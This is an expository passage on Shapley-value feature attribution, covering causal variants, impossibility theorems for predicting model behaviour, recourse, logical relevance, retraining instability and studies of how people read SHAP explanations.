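Efficiency holds for every cut that separates the sources from the output. The arrows carry 0.8 and 0.2 just after the sources, which are the asymmetric attributions, and 0 and 1 just before the model, which are the interventional attributions. The two explanations no longer conflict, because they describe different parts of the same path. The credit entering x2 also equals the credit leaving it.

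For nonlinear models, the method starts from the reference input and sends the actual values through the diagram one path at a time. It credits each change in the output to every arrow on that path, then averages the credits over many orderings of the paths. Wang and colleagues prove that this is the only method that satisfies linearity and efficiency at every cut, gives zero credit to arrows that never affect the output, and gives an arrow shared by two cuts the same credit in both.

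One test used the health records of 9,932 people. Conditional Shapley values gave a 40-year-old's age an attribution of −0.26, as if being older than the 35-year-old reference person reduced the risk of death. The interventional and asymmetric attributions were 0.10 and 0.16. The conditional value was negative because the person's magnesium level suggested someone older than 40. When the calculation included magnesium before age, adding the true age lowered the expected age and therefore the predicted risk.

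Shapley Flow needs the whole causal diagram, which is a demanding requirement. Wang and colleagues drew the diagram for the health data themselves and describe it as an oversimplification. They reply that other methods also make causal assumptions, but without stating them. That reply is fair for anyone who reads the attributions as causes in the world, but Janzing and colleagues' question about the model doesn't need such a diagram. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) also builds attributions from interventions on arrows.

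### Causes of the outcome itself

All the causal methods so far divide a prediction. In 2022, Yonghan Jung and colleagues proposed do-Shapley values to study the outcome Y itself, with v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. These values also add up, but their total is how far the expected outcome would move if someone set every feature to its value in x.

In the diabetes example, that total is zero because neither eating breakfast nor changing the glucose reading causes diabetes. Both features therefore get a do-Shapley value of 0, although the prediction is 0.416 above the baseline. A model can predict an outcome very well from the outcome's effects, but those features then have no causal effect on the outcome to divide among them.

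The names can be confusing. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses "causal Shapley value" as another name for the do-Shapley value. But when Martin and Haufe calculated Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values for the diabetes example, large breakfasts still got negative values. Changing only the breakfast leaves the model's average prediction at 0.15, because the meal also raises glucose and the two effects on the prediction cancel. The negative value comes from the other order, when someone first fixes the glucose and then increases the breakfast.

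*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example in which a variable has a nonzero attribution but does not cause the predicted outcome. X causes M, M causes Y, and a model predicts M as 0.5·X + 0.5·Y. When X and Y are both 1, the prediction is 0.5 above the baseline, and causal SHAP values divide this difference into 0.375 for X and 0.125 for Y. Changing Y would change the model's prediction of M, but not M itself.

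#### A repair that gives up the sum

Martin and Haufe want a method that keeps glucose as a sign of diabetes and gives no credit to breakfast. Their cc-Shapley values treat the feature under study differently from the features that form its context. They observe the first and intervene on the others, so a feature's contribution to a context S is

E[Y | xᵢ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

Fixing glucose by intervention no longer makes breakfast informative about diabetes, so the attribution to carbohydrates is exactly 0. Glucose's attribution stays at 0.594, which now exceeds the difference of 0.416 between the prediction and the baseline.

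Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their values do not add up in general. The telescoping proof requires each coalition to have one value, whichever feature was added last. Here the value of the same pair of features depends on whether glucose or breakfast is the observed feature. This unequal treatment removes the false association, so imposing efficiency afterwards would bring some of that association back. In the example, restoring the total with equal corrections would give breakfast an attribution of −0.089.

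They also applied the method to real measurements of eight proteins with a known causal diagram, predicting the level of one protein, PKA. When another protein, PKC, was considered alone, high levels of it went with slightly higher PKA, but the ordinary Shapley values for those high levels were mixed or negative. The cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive association.

#### Where the causal diagram comes from

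The causal methods are only as reliable as the diagram they use. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) uses salaries to show why a diagram is necessary. Education affects salary partly through seniority, and the interventional value function misses that part. The conditional one includes it, but also treats education as evidence about age, which education doesn't affect. The paper estimates all the necessary effects from one structural causal model, which combines a diagram with an equation for each variable.

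*Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the causal diagram from data and uses the estimated strength of direct and indirect effects in its attributions. Learning a diagram is possible in some cases, such as linear systems with suitable noise, but Martin and Haufe warn that it is difficult in general and often requires expert knowledge. The attributions will still add up if the learned arrow between two features points the wrong way.

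*Null importance* (2026) proves that a feature with no causal effect on the prediction gets a causal Shapley value of zero. But even with the right diagram, a value of zero doesn't show that a feature has no effect, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. In the earlier admissions model, for example, the two features are independent, so the causal and interventional values are the same, and gender gets zero in a department where gender alone decides who gets in.

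Applied researchers rarely state the assumptions that a causal reading needs. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, confusing attributions with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields, though it doesn't estimate how often this happens. In their second diabetes example, Martin and Haufe simulated patients for whom a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, with glucose and average blood sugar as the other features. The ordinary Shapley values showed a high body mass index lowering the predicted risk, so a reader who saw them in a published chart could conclude that being heavier is protective.

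### Why effects need not add up

In the earlier OR example, each feature gets 1/2 at (1, 1) when the reference is (0, 0), although changing either one back to 0 does nothing. Now suppose the model returns 1 only if both features are 1. Each feature again gets 1/2, but changing either one back to 0 lowers the output by 1:

| | Either feature is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution of each feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |
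| Sum of attributions | 1 | 1 |
| Drop in output if one feature changes back | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two separate drops | 0 | 2 |

These causal facts about two very simple models are complete and correct, and the separate effects add up to 0 in one model and 2 in the other. Causes can substitute for each other or depend on each other, so their separate effects need not sum to the total change.

The same problem arises with causal chains, even in a linear model. In the worked example where x1 causes x2, setting x1 to 1 raises the prediction by 0.8, and setting x2 to 1 raises it by 1. Both are true total effects, and they sum to 1.8 because the effect of x1 passes through x2. Causal Shapley values must sum to 1, so they give x1 only half of its effect. Asymmetric Shapley values give x1 its full 0.8 and x2 the remaining 0.2.

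#### Responsibility instead of effect

A defender of Shapley values can reply that a share of responsibility is not meant to be the size of an effect. If two factories each release enough waste to kill all the fish in a river, neither could have saved the fish by stopping alone. A court might still order each to pay for half the damage. The payments should add up to the total damage, and equal shares are reasonable because the factories did the same thing.

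Heskes and colleagues point to research on causal responsibility, which studies how people credit an effect to several contributing causes.

The comparison with responsibility is a good defence of making attributions add up, provided users read the numbers as shares. A share of one half doesn't tell a regulator whether closing one factory would have saved the fish. The defence also leaves open how to divide the responsibility. Heskes and colleagues cite one theory in which people judge causes by imagining events in different orders, which favours averaging over all orders. In another, people mainly credit or blame the root cause in a chain of events over time, which favours putting causes before their effects. If x1 is the season and x2 the temperature, the first theory supports shares of 0.4 for the season and 0.6 for the temperature, and the second supports 0.8 and 0.2. Heskes and colleagues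 say the choice may depend on the context, and call for studies of which explanations meet users' needs.

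## Can a user predict the model's behaviour from its attributions?

The fact that attributions add up does not guarantee that they predict how a model would respond to a different input, although people often use them that way. A rejected applicant who sees a large negative attribution for debt may expect the score to rise if the debt shrinks, but additivity does not guarantee this. Nor does it guarantee that the model ignores a feature whose attribution is zero, as an auditor might conclude.

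Kumar and colleagues show how the applicant's reasoning can fail in a model with a single feature. Their model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², the feature follows the standard normal distribution, and the input is x = 1. The prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0, so the feature's attribution is +2. Any change in x would lower the score, because 2 is the highest score this model can give. But someone who sees the positive attribution and knows that 1 is above the feature's average might expect a higher x to raise the score.

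The same model gives the feature an attribution of 1 at both x = 0 and x = 2, since the output is 1 at both points. A small increase in x raises the output at x = 0 and lowers it at x = 2.

Choosing a more useful baseline, such as an applicant who got the desired outcome, doesn't fully solve this. Kumar and colleagues point out that the effect of changing one feature to that applicant's value is only one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages. In the running example, f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0, 0), x2 has an attribution of 1, but setting x2 to 0 lowers the output by 2.

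### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this problem affects a large class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They treat the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses about the model near the input. For example, raising a feature slightly may either raise the output or lower it. The user looks at the attributions and picks an answer by some rule, which may involve chance. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

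- Sensitivity is the probability of answering "rises" when the output does rise, for whichever rising model the rule handles worst.
- Specificity is the probability of answering "falls" when the output does fall, for whichever falling model the rule handles worst.

Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which sum to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a higher sum.

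The theorem covers attribution methods that are linear and complete (another word for efficient). The proof needs these properties only for additive models, g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d), where each feature has its own function. In such a model, the attribution of feature j must be gⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of gⱼ over the baseline distribution.

There are also two assumptions about the setting. The baseline distribution must sometimes produce values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough that a model can change outside that neighbourhood while staying the same near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues think neural networks easily satisfy the second assumption.

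#### How the construction works

Suppose a feature x is spread evenly between 0 and 10 in the baseline distribution, the input has x = 5, and the user wants to know how the output changes as x increases from 4 to 6. In this range, one model returns x, so its output rises, while another returns 10 − x, so its output falls. Outside the range, both return a constant c.

Both models predict 5 at the input, and both average 5 between 4 and 6. That range has a probability of 0.2, so the average prediction is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8·c. The attribution is therefore 5 − 1 − 0.8·c = 4 − 0.8·c for both models:

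| Output outside 4 to 6 | Attribution if the output rises near 5 | Attribution if the output falls near 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −4 | −4 |

We can give the feature any attribution by choosing c, without changing the model's behaviour between 4 and 6. (The models jump at 4 and 6, but steep slopes would also work, with a small adjustment to c.) With more features, we can set each attribution separately by adding up one such function per feature.

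For any set of attributions a user might see, there is a model with exactly those attributions whose output rises and another whose output falls. If the rule answers "rises" with probability p given these attributions, it is right with probability p about the first model and 1 − p about the second. Its sensitivity therefore can't exceed p and its specificity can't exceed 1 − p, so they sum to at most 1.

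The same construction shows that an auditor can't judge a feature's effect near the input from its attribution. In a model that returns 5 everywhere between 4 and 6, the feature also has an attribution of 4 − 0.8·c. The attribution can therefore be large when the feature has no effect near the input, or zero when the effect there is strong.

#### Is efficiency to blame?

Efficiency is partly why attributions can fail to predict a model's behaviour. An attribution that accounts for the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline must depend on what the model does far from the input. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient gives the slope at the input and doesn't add up to that difference.

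Giving up efficiency by replacing the Shapley value with another semivalue would not help, because the construction uses only additive models, for which all semivalues give the same interventional attributions.

A nearby baseline is more useful. If the single reference value is 4.5, the rising model's attribution is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 and the falling model's is 5 − 5.5 = −0.5. The user can now tell the models apart because each attribution compares two outputs inside the neighbourhood of interest.

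### From the worst case to ordinary models

By the theorem, no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing for every model in the class. This is a worst-case result, so it does not establish how well a rule does on the models people actually train.

A user can predict a linear model's behaviour from its interventional attributions. Dividing a feature's attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its average gives the feature's coefficient. The only exception is a feature exactly at its average, which gets an attribution of zero whatever its coefficient.

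But the problem returns even in fairly simple models. One example is c₁·x + c₂·x², where x is a standard normal feature. At x = 1, x² equals its average of 1, so the squared term contributes nothing to the attribution, which is c₁. The slope there is c₁ + 2·c₂, which can take any value for a given attribution because c₂ can be anything. In Kumar and colleagues' model, c₁ = 2 and c₂ = −1, so the attribution is 2 and the slope is 0.

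To see what happens on average, suppose the coefficients of a polynomial are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The user guesses that the output is rising at x = 1 if the attribution is positive and falling if it is negative:

| Highest power of x | Chance that the guess is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 52% |

With a highest power of 4, the user would do better by predicting the opposite of what the attribution suggests. The term x⁴ averages 3, so at x = 1 it is below its average even though it is rising. These percentages depend on the assumed coefficients and the chosen input, and trained models are not random polynomials. But they show that the attribution can carry some information about the slope on average, and that the amount can change abruptly between classes of models.

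Someone may also build a worst case on purpose. Slack and colleagues (2020), cited by Kumar and colleagues, devised models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial mixtures that KernelSHAP feeds them, so the explanations made the models look fair. An auditor who relies on explanations from the company under investigation has reason to care about guarantees, even if such models rarely arise by accident.

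The theorem is also narrower than its title suggests. For SHAP, Bilodeau and colleagues proved it only with the interventional value function. A user with attributions for many inputs may also know more than a user with one set. For a GAM, for example, the user can read a feature's slope off a plot of its attributions against its values.

### Asking the model directly

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the input and seeing what the model does. They compared methods on eight datasets using ROC curves, which show how often a rule detects the behaviour against how often it raises a false alarm. They conclude that once a task is concretely defined, repeatedly evaluating the model can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated.

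Testing the model directly can take few evaluations. Suppose an applicant wants to know whether any income in some range would lead to approval. If at least 10% of the incomes in that range would, 30 random tries have at most about a 4% chance of missing all of them, since 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. By comparison, estimating Shapley values from 50 coalitions with 100 reference inputs each takes 5,000 runs of the model.

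Before running any tests, the user has to decide what to ask, including which features may change, by how much, and what counts as a different result. SHAP doesn't require this decision. This is part of its appeal, but it also means that the attributions may not answer the user's question.

Direct tests also have limits. Changing one feature at a time can miss interactions, as with the two inputs of OR, and changing several at once requires many more combinations. The changed inputs may also be unrealistic. A rejected applicant usually can't run the bank's model, so the attributions may be the only information they have.

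### Advice on what to change

An explanation provides recourse if it helps someone get a better outcome. Kumar and colleagues contrast Shapley values with methods designed for this purpose. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, which compare a person with someone who got the desired result. In 2019, Ustun and colleagues considered only features that the person can change. Shapley values aren't restricted to such features, and they don't indicate which change to make.

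Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved that, in general, no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if, roughly, its attributions point towards a change that achieves the user's goal whenever one is available. It is robust if a small change in the input doesn't cause a large change in the attributions. So, in general, a better attribution method could give reliable advice only by giving up robustness.

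A model with one feature, x, is enough to show why. Suppose it returns |x|, the distance of x from zero. A person can change x by at most 1 and needs to raise the output by at least 0.9. At x = 0.2, increasing x by 1 raises the output by 1, but decreasing x by 1 raises it by only 0.6. The attribution should therefore be positive, to indicate that x should increase. At x = −0.2 it should be negative, because only decreasing x reaches the goal. If the attribution changes smoothly between these two points, it must be zero somewhere in between. There, the person could still reach the goal, but the attribution wouldn't indicate which way to change x.

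People cannot use SHAP for recourse in this example. If the baseline distribution is uniform between −2 and 2, the average output is 1, and the attribution is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 at both x = 0.2 and x = −0.2. Two people with these inputs get identical explanations, even though one needs to raise x and the other needs to lower it.

This argument doesn't depend on efficiency, so relaxing the sum rule wouldn't avoid its conclusion. Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Counterfactual explanations have the same problem if they return only one suggestion. One solution is to return several attributions. Near zero in the example, these would include both directions, and the person could choose either.

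### Features that guarantee a prediction

Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and Olivier Létoffé raise a different objection. They show that Shapley values can rank the features that are enough to guarantee a prediction below others that play no part in guaranteeing it.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, use a small regression tree with two features:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
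|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four inputs are equally likely, and the input to explain is (1, 1). Whenever x1 is 1, the output is 1, whatever the value of x2. The set {x1} is therefore what *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls an abductive explanation, a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. The paper notes that such a set can be read as a rule, which here is "if x1 = 1, then the output is 1". A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not.

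The Shapley values give the opposite impression. The average output is 0.75. Knowing x1 raises the expected output to 1, while knowing x2 raises it to 1.25. So x1 contributes 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, for an attribution of 0, even though x1 alone guarantees the prediction. Similarly, x2 contributes 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an attribution of 0.25. The two attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output, 1 − 0.75, as the efficiency axiom requires.

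(For regression, the definition needs a threshold for how much the output may move and still count as unchanged. Létoffé and colleagues set it at 0.5, but then an output of 1.5 would count as unchanged and x2 = 1 would also guarantee the prediction. Any smaller threshold gives the result they report.)

In this example, the irrelevant feature, x2, can still rank first when the attributions use a single baseline input. With a baseline of (0, 0), x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 1.

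#### How general are the counterexamples?

The earliest counterexamples looked artificial because they were classifiers whose classes had to be treated as numbers. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) answer this criticism in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* by proving that, for every number of features from four up, there is a classifier with only yes-or-no inputs and outputs in which an irrelevant feature has the largest attribution in absolute value.

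They also extend the result to regression. A general version of the tree has outputs 1 − 6α, 1 + 2α, 1 and 1, in the order of the table, and the tree above is the case α = 1/4. The attributions at (1, 1) are 0 for x1 and α for x2, so increasing α makes the irrelevant feature's attribution as large as we like. The same problem occurs in other examples where the output is smooth or has a limit on how fast it can change, so sudden jumps are not the cause.

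These proofs show that such models exist, but not how often a trained model behaves this way. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) treats the large number of counterexamples as comprehensive evidence that Shapley values will mislead people about arbitrarily many classifiers. That is true of possible classifiers, but it doesn't show whether Shapley values will mislead a bank about the one credit model it uses.

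#### A new value function

The argument has changed over time. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presented itself as a refutation of the best-known work on the subject. NeurIPS rejected it, and the paper refers readers to the public reviews. By 2025, Létoffé and colleagues had concluded that the fault lay entirely with the value function and that Shapley values themselves could be kept. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) takes the same position and calls the repaired values corrected SHAP scores.

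Létoffé and colleagues propose several new value functions. One is the proportion of inputs on which the output stays the same, or close enough, when the features in S keep their values. Another is stricter, and equals 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the regression tree, with a threshold below 0.5, they give:

| Value function | v(∅) | v({x1}) | v({x2}) | v({x1, x2}) | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
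|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Proportion unchanged | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guarantee | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The attributions in all three rows satisfy efficiency, but only those in the first row add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Those in the second add up to the rise in the proportion of unchanged outputs, from 0.5 to 1, and those in the third add up to the value of a guarantee, which is always 1.

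With the guarantee, a feature's attribution is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. But the attributions no longer show how much a feature changes the output, or in which direction. They would be the same if the −0.5 in the tree were −500. They can also be harder to calculate. For some logical circuits, ordinary SHAP values can be calculated exactly and quickly, but calculating attributions with the guarantee is NP-hard, so no fast method for all cases is known.

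The proportion version is easier to add to existing software, because you only need to run SHAP on a new model that returns 1 if the output is unchanged and 0 otherwise. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six decision trees from earlier counterexamples, with 112 possible inputs in total. The ordinary SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified version never did. But this version isn't guaranteed to prevent this error for other models. If a classifier that outputs 0 or 1 predicts 1, the new model is identical to the old one, so the attributions stay the same.

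#### Did SHAP promise to find relevant features?

A defender of SHAP can reply that logical relevance is the wrong standard. SHAP divides a change in the expected output, and learning that x2 = 1 does raise the expected output when x1 is unknown. Logical relevance ignores the size of an effect and how often it occurs, so a feature that could alter a decision for one input in a million would be as relevant as one that alters it for half of them. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* also defines "misleading" as disagreement with logical relevance, so by that definition any method that measures something else will sometimes mislead.

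This is a good defence of the calculation, but not of the way many people read the result. Létoffé and colleagues cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper as a source of the view that a value of zero means no contribution. The null player axiom guarantees only the reverse, that a feature which never contributes gets zero. In the tree, x1 gets zero although it contributes in both orders. A user who wants to know what would keep the prediction fixed should therefore ask for an abductive explanation rather than infer the answer from SHAP values.

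Relevance can also mean statistical association with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations for giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no such association but help the model use other features. Suppose x1 is a signal plus noise, and x2 measures the noise alone. The model x1 − x2 recovers the signal exactly, although x2 by itself can't predict it. The breakfast in the earlier diabetes example is also a suppressor variable.

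Whether x2 should get credit depends on what the user wants to know. A nonzero attribution would mislead a scientist looking for variables associated with the signal, but a zero would mislead someone trying to predict the model's behaviour, because changing x2 changes the output.

### What if the model is retrained?

Companies retrain their models, so a user may want to know whether an explanation will still hold for the next version. Two models can predict equally well while using different features, which researchers call the Rashomon property. If features x1 and x2 are nearly identical, one version may rely on x1 and the next on x2.

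*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under these conditions, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete ("complete" here means that it ranks all the features, not that the attributions add up). A faithful ranking puts x1 first for one version and x2 first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. Leaving the two features unranked avoids the contradiction, but then the ranking isn't complete. The result doesn't depend on how the attributions are calculated, and the paper includes a proof checked in the proof assistant Lean.

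The size of the problem depends on the type of model. A lasso may drop one of two correlated features, so the paper gives an infinite ratio between their attributions. The paper argues informally that the imbalance in random forests shrinks as the number of trees grows. A team could therefore reduce the problem by averaging over several trained models, but the ranking would then describe the average, not any single model.

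Shapley values aren't enough to predict what happens when a feature is removed and the model is retrained. Fryer and colleagues showed with examples that a feature with a positive Shapley value may add nothing to a model that already has the other features.

### How people read the numbers

Kumar and colleagues review several early studies of whether users make these mistakes. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists who used interpretability tools, including the SHAP software. Many trusted the tool too much, using a SHAP analysis to decide whether a model was ready for deployment without an accurate idea of what the analysis represents.

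Attributions can also seem convincing because they match what people already believe. In Passi and Jackson's 2018 study of a corporate data science team, managers at one meeting immediately judged a model useful after seeing that some of its most important features matched their business intuition. When other features looked wrong, a data scientist explained that models process data differently from humans. Someone who accepts both responses can treat almost any list of features as support for a model.

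In an experiment also from 2018, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested both whether people could predict a model's output and whether they used it well. Participants who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following its predictions when doing so would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. The study tested simple models shown in full, not SHAP, so it gives only indirect evidence about attributions.

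In 2019, Weerts and colleagues gave people SHAP explanations and asked them to judge whether a model's predictions were correct, but found no evidence that the explanations helped. SHAP's sum rule gives little reason to expect them to help, because the attributions add up to the model's prediction whether or not it is right.

These studies are from 2018 to 2020, when SHAP was still new to many users. People with more training may do better now, but training can't supply information that the attributions don't contain. Kumar and colleagues suggest starting from specific questions, such as whether someone made an error in processing a feature or whether removing it would improve accuracy, and then testing whether an explanation helps people answer them.
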